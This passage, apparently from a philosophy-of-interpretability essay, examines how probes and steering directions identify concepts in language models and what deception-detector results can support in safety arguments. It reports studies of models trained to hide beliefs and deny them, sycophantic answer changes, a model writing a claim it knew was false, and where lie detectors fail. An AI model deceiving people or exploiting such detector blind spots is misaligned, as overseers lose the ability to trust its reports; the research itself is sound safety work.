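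On this definition, a network can pass every test in the set without having the concept, and altering the task is the way to find out. Boge's example is an image generator in which researchers had found units that corresponded to trees. Switching off more of these units produced pictures with fewer trees, as one would expect if the units functioned as a concept of a tree. But other units produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms, and a person who has the concept of a bed doesn't connect beds with smudges. Boge concludes that the network had probably learned which patterns of pixels occur together, not what a bedroom contains.

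This inference seems hasty. The smudges show a fault in the generator, but a person who has the concept of a bed can still draw one badly. Boge's general method is better than the example because it helps researchers decide where to look. A direction that behaves like T + 0.5N works well enough for sorting reviews but fails when an owner wants to track the service from month to month.

Boge's term "proxy" also covers less than Klein's result, because a proxy has to play a causal role, while a probe can pick up the food in a review even if the model doesn't use that direction. A network can also depart from the human concept without this being a defect. Boge's "actually smart Hans" succeeds because it tracks a feature that generalizes well and that people have no concept for yet.

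### Truth and the things that go with it

Levinstein and Herrmann's truth probes had already shown the same problem when they failed on negated statements. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) reports that adding negated sentences to the training data helped only a little, with accuracy on new negated sentences still at just 53% to 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties the probes might have found instead of truth, such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". A probe for any of these would have done very well on the original data.

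Some correlates of a concept are easy to rule out. Researchers can use reviews that describe good food and bad service to test which of the two a direction tracks, and popular misconceptions to test whether a direction tracks truth or what most people believe. Truth is much harder to separate from expert opinion, because researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and those tend to be the ones that textbooks and experts agree on. They would need statements that the experts have got wrong, and labels more accurate than the experts' own.

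One method tries to do without labels. It looks for a probe that gives a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, as the probabilities of truth should. Levinstein and Herrmann object that for any property P,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1 ,$$

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" can meet the requirement as well as a probe for truth. In their own trial the result was cruder. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, and was right 55% of the time. It had mostly learned to spot the word "not".

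*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Marks and Tegmark responded to this challenge by building new datasets and using interventions to check that what they had found affected the output. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, then studied the negation problem across the layers of a Llama model. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, which means that the probes almost always scored false sentences above true ones. This would be expected if the probes registered whether the city and the country belong together and ignored "not". By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both sorts of sentence, so it had found something closer to truth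 than the correlate found by the early probes. Depth can't be the whole explanation, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann had probed the late layers of their model.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that probes for one kind of truth, such as facts about the world, worked well on others, such as logic and fiction. But the probes did barely better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) when a model changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of cases combined did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training had failed to find it.

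Suppose instead that truth moves the activations along one direction for facts and another for flattery, and that each direction responds only to its own kind of case. The sum of the two directions would then separate true from false in both, even though the model represented nothing common to the two kinds of case. Ying and colleagues define truth directions purely by what a probe can read, so the sum would count as one. A realist would want to know more before calling it the model's representation of truth.

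These correlates still cause problems for lie detection. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which Cooney had verified in the models' written reasoning. Detectors that worked on models instructed to lie did much worse on these models, and Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Falsehood is also only a correlate of deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false, so even a perfect falsehood detector would miss this deception.

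### Who chooses the nuisances?

A strict operationalist can add to the declared criteria that the score must move by less than 0.1 of the gap when only the food changes. The direction that used to pass then fails, and no deeper notion of service sentiment seems necessary.

We treat food as a nuisance because we already know that an opinion of the soup isn't an opinion of the waiter. The score will also move when someone changes "slow" to "glacial" or adds that the waiter apologised, and nobody would count those movements against it. Without some intended meaning for the score, we would have no better reason to rule out its responding to the soup than its responding to the waiter.

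The operationalist might answer that the choice of score depends on its purpose. An owner deciding whether to retrain the waiters needs a score that ignores the cook. This is a good answer for restaurants, but it makes the choice depend on what the score should predict when someone changes the staff, which is already a small piece of a nomological network. The operationalist might also say that the judges' verdicts are just another operation. But Klein's two judges often disagreed, and if each judge's verdict defined the target, they would be judging two different concepts. Requiring both to accept an edit makes sense only as a way to catch mistakes about one target.

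On the strict view, we also can't say that the team has improved its test of service sentiment, just as we couldn't say that the second Othello team had corrected the first. *Operationism again* argues that several measurements can share a concept only if the concept is in some way distinct from the operations. Modest operationalists avoid this problem by reporting which nuisances were tested along with the pass.

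### Two properties that never part

Food and service are an easier case for realists because one can be good when the other is bad, and the score either follows the food or doesn't. The case is harder when two properties have always occurred together. If every text in a model's training data that praised the service also praised the food, it is hard to say which of the two the model would represent.

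The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the general form of this puzzle, which Landau and Keren (2026) apply to neural networks in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. A horse in poor light may set off the state that dogs usually set off. This is a mistake if the state means "dog" but not if it means "dog, or horse in poor light", and the same goes for "negative" and "negative or very long" in the film-review case. We can't tell from correlation alone which the state means, however much data we collect. The problem may be worse in larger models, since Landau and Keren cite a proof that the number of possible chance correlations between activations and a target property grows with scale.

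If a state represents what evolution or, as Shea allows, learning has shaped it to respond to, this rules out many accidental correlates, but not perfect ones. If food and service were perfectly correlated in training, a state that tracked food would have reduced the training loss just as much as one that tracked service. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports Fodor's version of the objection. If all and only flies are small, dark flying things, biology gives no reason to say that a hungry animal represents one rather than the other.

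Shea's emphasis on how the rest of the system uses a state is more promising. If later layers turn the state into words about waiters and never about soup, that is a reason to say it represents service, even though the two opinions always occurred together in the input. We couldn't learn this by erasing the direction. Williams and colleagues note Harding's argument that one common erasure method can't distinguish the proposed content from a confounding one, because removing the direction removes whatever it carried.

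A researcher can also write the missing review, with good food and bad service, and see whether the score follows the food or the service. The result is strong evidence if the model was trained on such cases. If it wasn't, a score that follows the food might mean that the state stood for food all along, or that it stood for service and the model got an unfamiliar case wrong. The researcher then has to look again at how later layers use the state.

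When no text could separate two properties, the realist can accept, as Harding does, that there may be no fact about which one the model represents. This matters little, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour. But truth and expert opinion do differ, sometimes on questions where we would most like a model's help. Strict operationalism doesn't allow for the possibility that a model tracks one rather than the other whether or not anyone can label the cases that would show which.

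The construct-validity reading requires the kind of discriminant evidence that Campbell and Fiske described. Each of Klein's experiments provides this evidence for only one named nuisance variable, so a service score that is unaffected by the food may still respond to the prices. Klein regards passing as necessary evidence for construct validity, but not as enough to establish it.

Whether a direction even needs to pass the food test depends on what its score is supposed to measure. If the score is meant to measure the reviewer's opinion of the service, it shouldn't change with the food. But if it is meant to measure the model's own impression of the service, and the model has formed only a single impression of the whole restaurant, a direction that captured that impression faithfully would fail the test. Removing the food's effect would then make the score a less accurate measure of the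 model's impression, even as it came closer to the reviewer's opinion. The large overlap in the restaurant data is compatible with the model having a single impression, but edits to the text alone can't show whether it represents the two opinions separately somewhere else.

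## When different tests pick out different directions

Suppose the film-review team searches for negative sentiment twice. First they train a probe on labelled reviews, which gives a direction with an AUROC of 0.97, but steering along it hardly changes what the model writes. Then they search for the direction that makes the model's writing most negative. This one steers well but has an AUROC of only 0.70. The two directions are 80 degrees apart. The model might have two concepts where people have one word, one for recognizing negative text and one for producing it. It might have one concept that the searches located badly. Or it might have no such concept, and each search found a direction that happened to suit its own test.

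### Readable but apparently unused

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, chose a task where the right answer is always known. They trained tiny two-layer networks, with at most 64 numbers per activation, on balanced brackets such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open, so the network must find that open bracket. It less obviously needs the depth (how many brackets are open) or the distance between two brackets in the nesting, but probes found some trace of both in the activations.

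The depth probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the true depth on ordinary sequences, at 0.38 on more deeply nested ones and at 0.18 on much longer ones. Depth was therefore only weakly readable on the new inputs. The predictions still partly followed the order of the true depths, but their errors were larger than those from always predicting the average depth.

The researchers then removed the directions that the probes had found. In four harder versions of the task, where a probe explained 71% to 89% of the variance in depth, removing the directions for depth did not reduce accuracy. The table compares two removals for distance with blocking the network's attention, the mechanism that lets one position use information from earlier ones.

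| Intervention | Accuracy lost (points) | Loss with a random target |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 2 dimensions found by the distance probe | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| Remove 8 dimensions found by the distance probe | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| Block attention to the matching bracket | 96.7 | 1.4 |

The timing of the removals weakens the conclusion that the network doesn't use depth or distance. Sharma and colleagues trained the probes on the output of the last layer, after attention has already retrieved the matching bracket. Removing directions there can't affect that retrieval, so the network may have used depth or distance earlier and no longer need them. When they removed the probes' directions from the vectors that determine where attention goes, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from a level close to 1. They don't report a control that removes random directions from these vectors, so removing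 other directions might have reduced attention as much.

The result of a use test can also depend on which layer it targets. The researchers trained four networks to match a verb to its subject, and blocking one attention link in the second layer reduced the accuracy of three of them to chance. The fourth did part of the matching in the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked the link in both layers. A use test limited to one layer chosen in advance might have missed this.

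### A direction that would not steer

People tend to gamble more after a paper loss than after a loss they have settled, which economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for the distinction between paper and realized outcomes in Gemma 3 4B. They computed a direction by subtracting the average layer 18 activations for one kind of prompt from those for the other, using 756 pairs of prompts. The direction separated the two kinds on held-out pairs, including 40 new pairs written by another model, though less clearly on prompts that asked for a risky choice.

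For the use test, the researchers steered the model on 648 prompts that asked for a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change was zero at every steering strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "realized", but it also rose by 12 francs when they steered the other way. Within matched pairs, the difference in score had almost no correlation with the difference in wager (0.07) or in risk level (0.00).

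The failure is hard to interpret because the positive control was weak. Walsh and Barkett also asked the model to label each scenario as paper or realized. Strong steering raised the share it labeled realized from 14% to 20%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 12%, but accuracy stayed near 52%. Some of these prompts contained the instructions twice. The model could barely apply the distinction when asked, so it is poorly suited to testing whether the distinction affects its bets.

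The choice of behaviour is also a problem. Without steering, the language models in the study bet more after realized losses, whereas people bet less. The use test assumed a link between realization and risk that holds for people but that these models don't clearly show. A model could represent the difference between paper and realized losses well without betting less after realized ones.

### Inside a truth probe

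In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as the model judged factual statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. The probe's direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, as in the neutrino study, to break the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how well each lined up with the probe, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's answer. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists, although chance would give fewer than one.

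They then removed small sets of features and counted how many answers flipped between "true" and "false".

| What they removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features that contributed most to the score, counting how active they were | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
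| 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The model still gave a valid answer every time, so broken output doesn't explain the flips. The size of the edit doesn't explain them either. Removing the 16 shared features flipped twice as many answers as removing the 16 best-aligned ones, even though the shared features made up only 5.7% of the activation's length and the best-aligned ones made up 13.9%. The gap was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, where removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing features specific to the probe flipped 8.5%.

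However, removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the encoding test had found a direction the model uses. Tiwari and colleagues show that alignment alone is a bad guide to which components of that direction matter, because a feature can line up with the probe and hardly ever be active.

### Why the best probe need not steer best

Reading a concept and changing it favour different directions for a statistical reason, which Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, build into a single formula. Let Δμ be the mean difference between activations for texts with and without the concept. Let Σ_W be the within-class covariance, which records how widely texts of the same class spread in each direction. Then

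$$w_\lambda = \frac{(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu}{\lVert(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu\rVert} ,$$

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, the covariance hardly matters and the formula gives the mean difference. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot. If Σ_W has an inverse, the limit at λ = 0 is the Fisher discriminant, the best possible probe when both classes have normal distributions with the same covariance.

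In two dimensions, suppose the class averages differ by 2 on each axis, so Δμ = (2, 2). Within each class the variance is 15 on the first axis and 1 on the second.

| λ | Direction, before scaling | AUROC | Cosine with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.07, 1) | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 8 | (0.39, 1) | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Very large | (1, 1) | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The best probe almost ignores the first axis because it is so noisy. But a text that gains the concept moves along both axes on average, so a push along the second axis alone reproduces only part of the change. The two ends remain closely related. If Σ_h is the covariance of all the activations together, then

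$$\Sigma_h\, w_0 \propto \Delta\mu .$$

When each class has the same number of texts, multiplying the probe (0.07, 1) by Σ_h gives (2.07, 2.07), which points in the same direction as the mean difference. The probe and the mean difference can therefore point in different directions even when the classes differ in only one way and no second concept is involved.

Sadeghi and Becker tested probing and steering along the whole family of directions in three models, for truthfulness and for sentiment. A strong push can change the model's behaviour in general, so they compared directions at strengths that disturbed its predictions on neutral text equally. In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best with λ near the average within-class variance, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316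 times that variance. When they repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the mean difference as the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 cases.

How much the choice of direction matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. For sentiment, it steered 99% to 111% as strongly, so a team could use it for both probing and steering with little loss of steering strength. An intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% better than the mean difference, but when the probing and steering texts matched, this gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

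*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) improves probes' steering directly by restricting them to the directions that most influence later layers. The median gain in steering was 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. If detection and steering had depended on separate concepts, the restriction should have reduced accuracy much more.

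More than one direction may pass the same encoding test. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports two directions that both separated fake from real with an AUROC of about 1, although the cosine between them was only 0.11. Neither was closely aligned with the direction that changed the model's behaviour (cosines of 0.12 and −0.06). A small angle between a probe and a steering direction is therefore informative, but a large angle may reflect only which of many good probes the researcher chose.

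### Containment and disentanglement

It is better to compare what remains after researchers remove a direction or a subspace. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, define four measures for this. Retention and leakage describe containment, meaning whether information about the concept lies inside the subspace and nowhere else. Purity and interference describe how well the subspace is disentangled from another concept. Their first example is gender in BERT's activations for short biographies, with 28 professions as the other concept. They estimated the gender subspace by logistic regression, an ordinary probing method, and by LEACE, a method for erasing concepts.

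| Measure | Definition | Logistic regression | LEACE | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for gender inside the subspace | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Leakage | Accuracy for gender outside it | 98.7% | 58.6% | 53.5% |
| Purity | Error rate for profession inside it | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Interference | Error rate for profession outside it | 25.5% | 26.5% | 25.3% |

Ideally, a probe on the subspace would be as accurate as a probe on the full activations (retention), and a new probe trained after deleting the subspace would be only as accurate as always guessing the more common gender (leakage). The two subspaces differ, but both keep all the information about gender that a linear probe can read. After researchers delete the subspace found by logistic regression, a new probe still predicts gender with 98.7% accuracy. Both subspaces would pass an encoding test, so that test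 alone would not distinguish them.

The two-dimensional example helps explain this. Removing the best probe's direction leaves mostly the first axis, on which the class averages still differ, so a new probe gets an AUROC of 0.63. Removing the mean difference leaves a direction on which the averages are equal, and the AUROC falls to 0.5. The BERT results fit this explanation. Another of the five methods uses the covariance between activations and labels, which for two classes amounts to the mean difference. It retained 99.1% and leaked 58.6%, almost the same as LEACE.

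Naowarat and colleagues interpret the high leakage as a sign that many directions carry the same information. They warn that a description of "the" gender subspace's geometry may apply only to the subspace that one method found. LEACE guarantees no leakage on the data used to fit it, but a little remained on new biographies, and leakage rose to 68.5% after further training of BERT.

Whether two concepts look disentangled can depend on which one is removed. Removing LEACE's gender subspace hardly affected profession, but removing its profession subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Some concepts also don't fit into a compact subspace. Looking for a single direction for "who is speaking" in the speech model HuBERT would be a mistake, because even 40 dimensions, found from 1,172 speakers, identified new speakers with only 60.9% accuracy. Using 500 dimensions raised accuracy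 to 77.4%, but a probe could then also recognize most speech sounds from the same subspace.

### How much freedom the search may have

All these methods look for straight lines or flat subspaces. Researchers who use causal abstraction instead write down a simple algorithm and test whether the network implements it. They run the network on two inputs, copy a state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm's output would if they copied the matching variable. A reversible function, called the alignment map, transforms the activations so that each of the algorithm's variables has a separate part.

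Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm fits any network under five assumptions. These are that there are countably many possible inputs, no layer loses information about the input, every layer can lead to every output, the network has enough parts in a suitable order to match the algorithm's steps, and the network solves the task.

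In practice, even the last assumption proved unnecessary. In one test story, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had a variable for the order in which the names appeared. With a complex map, copying this supposed variable worked almost every time in Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The map itself must therefore have supplied much of what the test seemed to find in the network.

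Linear maps gave more sensible results, since their success rose roughly as the model learned the task. But using only linear maps means assuming something about how the network encodes its variables, which is part of what researchers want to find out. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Sutter and colleagues offer no general way out and recommend linear maps only where there is reason to expect linear encoding. They do point to one useful check, testing on stories with names that had not appeared in training, which the complex map failed.

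*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can make a model appear to have a concept. The researchers looked for a feature that made verbs plural after a woman and singular after a man, although English uses the singular for both. Pythia-1b has one direction that separates female from male subjects and another that makes plural verbs more likely. A linear map joined the two, so that copying the state from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made a plural verb more likely. Nothing suggests that the model ever chooses verbs this way. In a related test, the researchers made the topic of a text, food or entertainment, appear to control its sentiment.

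A more tempting case concerned addition. The same method found a plausible feature in Llama 3.1 8B for carrying a one, and copying it changed the tens digit as expected. But removing its two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seemed to need them. (Networks sometimes compensate for missing parts, which makes this strong evidence rather than proof.)

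These parasite features are the clearest examples of the third possibility, that there is no concept. One direction separates the inputs, another steers the output, and a test that combines them passes even though the model doesn't connect them. To tell parasites from real concepts, Sutter and colleagues moved activations around the plane of the two directions and mapped the resulting outputs. For real subject-verb agreement, singular sentences already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural sentences in the region that produces plural verbs. For the parasites, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs along the other.

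A probe and a steering direction can be at right angles even when there is no parasite, because the covariance can turn a good probe away from the mean difference. A more useful check is whether texts with the concept already lie further along the steering direction. They do in the invented film-review case, where the steering direction has an AUROC of 0.70. An AUROC of 0.50 would have made the parasitic explanation much more plausible.

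### Two concepts, one or none?

Bridgman required operations that share a name to agree. Probing and steering don't agree, so a strict operationalist accepts two concepts, one measured by each procedure. But Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 directions per concept in each model and found them closely related through one formula, which a strict operationalist would have to treat as a fact about 14 different concepts. Modest operationalists can report which direction reads well and which steers well, which is often all that a user needs.

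Different abilities don't always require different concepts. Someone learning a language may understand a word for months before using it, but nobody concludes that they have one concept for listening and another for speaking. Realists can say the same of a model, but they have to explain why good tests disagree. The covariance explains some disagreements, redundancy explains others, and a badly chosen behaviour may explain the realization result.

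Redundancy is the riskiest of these explanations because researchers can use it to explain away almost any failed ablation, including the one in Llama 8B in the capitulation study. To make it testable, a realist should predict that removing one copy of the information will change the behaviour little, but removing every copy will change it substantially. If the behaviour stays the same even when newly trained probes perform at chance, the redundancy explanation fails, at least for information that linear probes can read.

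Realists also need a limit on what counts as finding a representation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that whether a network implements an algorithm is always relative to the translations that researchers allow, and that lax translations produce too many representations. They suggest judging which translations to allow by how well the resulting explanations generalize and predict. This makes the findings partly dependent on the researchers' methods, but once the permitted translations are fixed, whether any of them works on new cases depends on the network.

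On this basis, a single underlying representation would be a good explanation if four results came together:

1. Texts with the concept lie further along the steering direction than texts without it, and multiplying the probe by the covariance gives roughly the steering direction.
2. Among otherwise matched texts, a higher score goes with more of the expected behaviour.
3. Removing the subspace reduces new probes to chance and changes the behaviour, while other concepts survive.
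4. The same direction or map works on texts and tasks that played no part in the search, and the same search fails on an untrained network.

A parasite feature should fail the first test, and the realization direction failed the second. The gender subspace from logistic regression would fail the third because of its leakage, although a larger subspace might pass. The complex maps failed both parts of the fourth. The directions need not be the same, and for sentiment they can differ and still serve both purposes about equally well.

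Tests that agree only in part can support a narrower claim. If a probe works on new texts but removing everything it could read doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model contains the information but doesn't depend on it for that task. Depth in the bracket networks may be an example, but to find out, researchers would have to remove it before the attention step.

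## What a passed or failed test supports in a safety claim

Suppose a developer finds a direction that separates deceptive answers from honest ones and turns it into a deception detector by setting a cut-off on the score. The developer wants to cite the result in an argument that its model is safe to release, and could make any of four claims.

| Claim | What a study can measure | What it usually has to assume |
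|---|---|---|
| Error rate: the detector catches a stated share of the deceptive answers in a stated dataset, with a stated share of false alarms | The scores, the cut-off and the number of cases | The labels are right |
| Deployment: it will do as well in real use | The error rate on the dataset | Real deception resembles the labelled cases, or one internal cause produces the high scores in both; the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it |
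| Presence: the model represents deception | The encoding test, the use test, and the response to each nuisance attribute someone thought of | The labels are right, and no untested attribute explains the scores |
| Absence: the model does not represent deception | A failed test and a passed positive control | The test would have detected this concept too, and the model does not encode it at another layer or token, or in a form the probe can't read |

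A modest operationalist would accept only the error-rate claim. A realist can argue for any of the four claims but has to defend the assumptions listed on the right. On the construct-validity reading, each claim is only as well supported as its weakest premise, which is why Kane wanted people to write the premises down.

The claim that a detector works in deployment and the claim that the model represents deception don't imply each other. A model might represent deception even if the direction the developer uses to detect it captures it badly. A detector might also work in deployment because it responds to something that usually accompanies deception there, such as disobeying instructions.

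### The error rate

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known linear deception probe in 2025. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes its training data as true scientific facts that the model processed once after being told to be honest and once after being told to be dishonest. The examples labelled dishonest therefore contained no false statements, only an instruction to make them.

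According to Cooney, the original study reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Cooney repeated the work and found that the released code set the cut-off differently from the paper's description. The code pooled the token scores from all the calibration texts and took the 99th percentile, whereas the paper's method averages the token scores within each text first. With the cut-off corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive answers in a role-play dataset, not 96%. The AUROC would have been the same either way. Operationalists would point out that Cooney could correct the number without any view on what deception is.

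Wrong labels are harder to correct. In the Harm Pressure dataset, researchers ask a model questions relevant to biological weapons. If it answers correctly when the wording is harmless and wrongly when the user seems dangerous, they label the wrong answer a lie. Cooney had another model check the answer key for the samples from Llama 3.3 70B. It disagreed with the key on 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. In the worst case, where every disputed "lie" is a truthful answer, a perfect detector would flag only 66% of the labelled lies. The checking model may be wrong about some of them.

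### What counts as deceptive

A false answer is not necessarily deceptive, even when the answer key is perfect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need to evaluate such a detector. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve some further end, but much of what researchers label deceptive may be something simpler.

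Some misleading behavior may be reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have no aim of making Alice believe anything.

Role-play is another possibility. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and has an incident to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the documents were secure, which MASK would label dishonest. But it also described its own posture and its steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. (The question may itself have prompted the suspicion.)

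A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. By contrast, a single line telling Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always got it to drop its MASK characters. So when Gemini says that it is Qwen, it may be sincerely mistaken, although a researcher who had asked it earlier without the prompt would label the answer a lie.

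Some researchers therefore try to detect known falsehoods without judging intent. This helps, but the same ambiguities come back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored lower for honesty on MASK than other recent Claude models. Given a system prompt to write that the moon landing was faked, the model identified the claim as false in its reasoning but wrote it anyway because it judged the request low in harm. It recognized the falsehood, but it is much less clear that it was trying to deceive anyone.

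Cooney's trained models have better labels than most. Some learned to treat every user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a diary entry into French, one wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. On new prompts where gender mattered but wasn't asked about, models trained from one base model acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases, and those trained from the other did so in 78%. Cronbach and Meehl would have favored this evidence, because a single belief, that the user is female, explains the translations and makes the denial a lie.

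But these labels are also biased. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers already need some way to detect the belief, and Cooney kept only cases where it appeared in the model's written reasoning. The test therefore excludes lies that leave no trace in the reasoning, which may be the hardest to detect. This selection partly explains why a language model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82.

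### From the dataset to deployment

A random sample of real conversations with reliable labels supports a deployment claim most directly. A modest operationalist can accept this evidence because the test distribution is deployment itself. This method works for behaviour that is common and easy to recognize, but strategic deception is neither. Cooney points out, as do Smith and colleagues, that nobody has examples of highly capable models lying about their goals.

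A realist instead assumes that the same internal cause operates in the test and in deployment. Smith and colleagues compare this with interrogation, which works on people, to the extent that it does, because lying tends to make them anxious. If deception in models also had a consistent accompanying sign, or a single internal feature, a detector trained on easy lies could catch difficult ones.

So far the evidence for such a cause is mixed. In Cooney's tests, the Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on models instructed to lie but 0.52 on the trained models, where guessing gives 0.50. A probe that reads the activations while the model answers "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. When Cooney instructed an ordinary model to keep the gender secret, the Goldowsky-Dill probe was already at chance, while the "Did you lie?" probe still reached 0.85. Training therefore seems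 to have caused the decline in the "Did you lie?" probe, but the Goldowsky-Dill probe never worked on this kind of lie.

The AUROC of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a realist can say that something carried over. But the cut-off Cooney had set on ordinary text did not carry over. With 1% false alarms, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that the detector catches only 5% of lies.

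The difference is large for a developer who finds a low score reassuring. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal. The developer asks about it, the model denies it, and the detector doesn't flag the denial. If the detector catches 73% of such lies with 1% false alarms, the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 6%. If it catches 5%, the chance falls only to 19%. In Cooney's example, a safety argument might need 95% confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. The better detector gets the developer to about 94%, and only if its error rates hold for this model. Asking ten times won't help much if the detector misses the lie for the same reason each time.

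### The flat-earther and the square brackets

Von Klinski and colleagues examined what else lie detectors respond to. They had three models play 15 characters, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, who deny established facts. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the same model consistently said as an ordinary assistant.

At first, each false answer followed the character's prompt and each true answer followed the ordinary one. A probe could score well by telling the prompts apart, so the researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also wrote questions where the correct answer broke an instruction. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B and includes a probe that Cundy and Gleave trained on pairs of true and false answers to identical prompts.

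| Probe | Separate prompts | Same character's prompt | Correct answer breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Cundy and Gleave | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

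In the last column, all four earlier probes tended to rate a wrong answer that followed instructions as more honest than a right answer that went against them. A developer who had seen only the first column could have chosen any of these probes.

One test counts against reading the low scores in the middle column as a sign that the probe tracks a character's beliefs. A flat-earther who says that the Earth is round is, in character, saying something he doesn't believe, so a probe that tracked his beliefs should flag that answer, and its AUROC would fall below 0.5. The researchers tested this with characters who privately held a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. Cooney's probe tracked the truth rather than the character's belief almost every time (0.993), although a character with one odd belief about arithmetic is much less vivid than a flat-earther. In Gemma 4 the same probe passed all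 three of the researchers' checks for nuisance attributes almost perfectly, yet it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt, so something not yet identified must explain that failure.

The researchers' own probe did well partly because its training data included questions the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so the perfect scores in the last column are unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with the shared prompt is more impressive because the characters were not in its training data. But all of this evidence comes from short exchanges in which the prompt openly assigns a role. The researchers expect that there are more nuisance attributes to find and that their probe might fail on those.

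The false alarm rate may also change in deployment. Natarajan and colleagues report that probes trained on pairs of instructions often flag fiction and role-play. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary requests could have a much higher rate on a service for novelists.

### Presence and absence

A developer who claims that a model represents deception needs most of what the realist reading requires, including evidence that the model uses that representation. A probe that rates "(13)" as less honest than "[11]" is poor evidence for this claim, even if it has a low error rate on another dataset.

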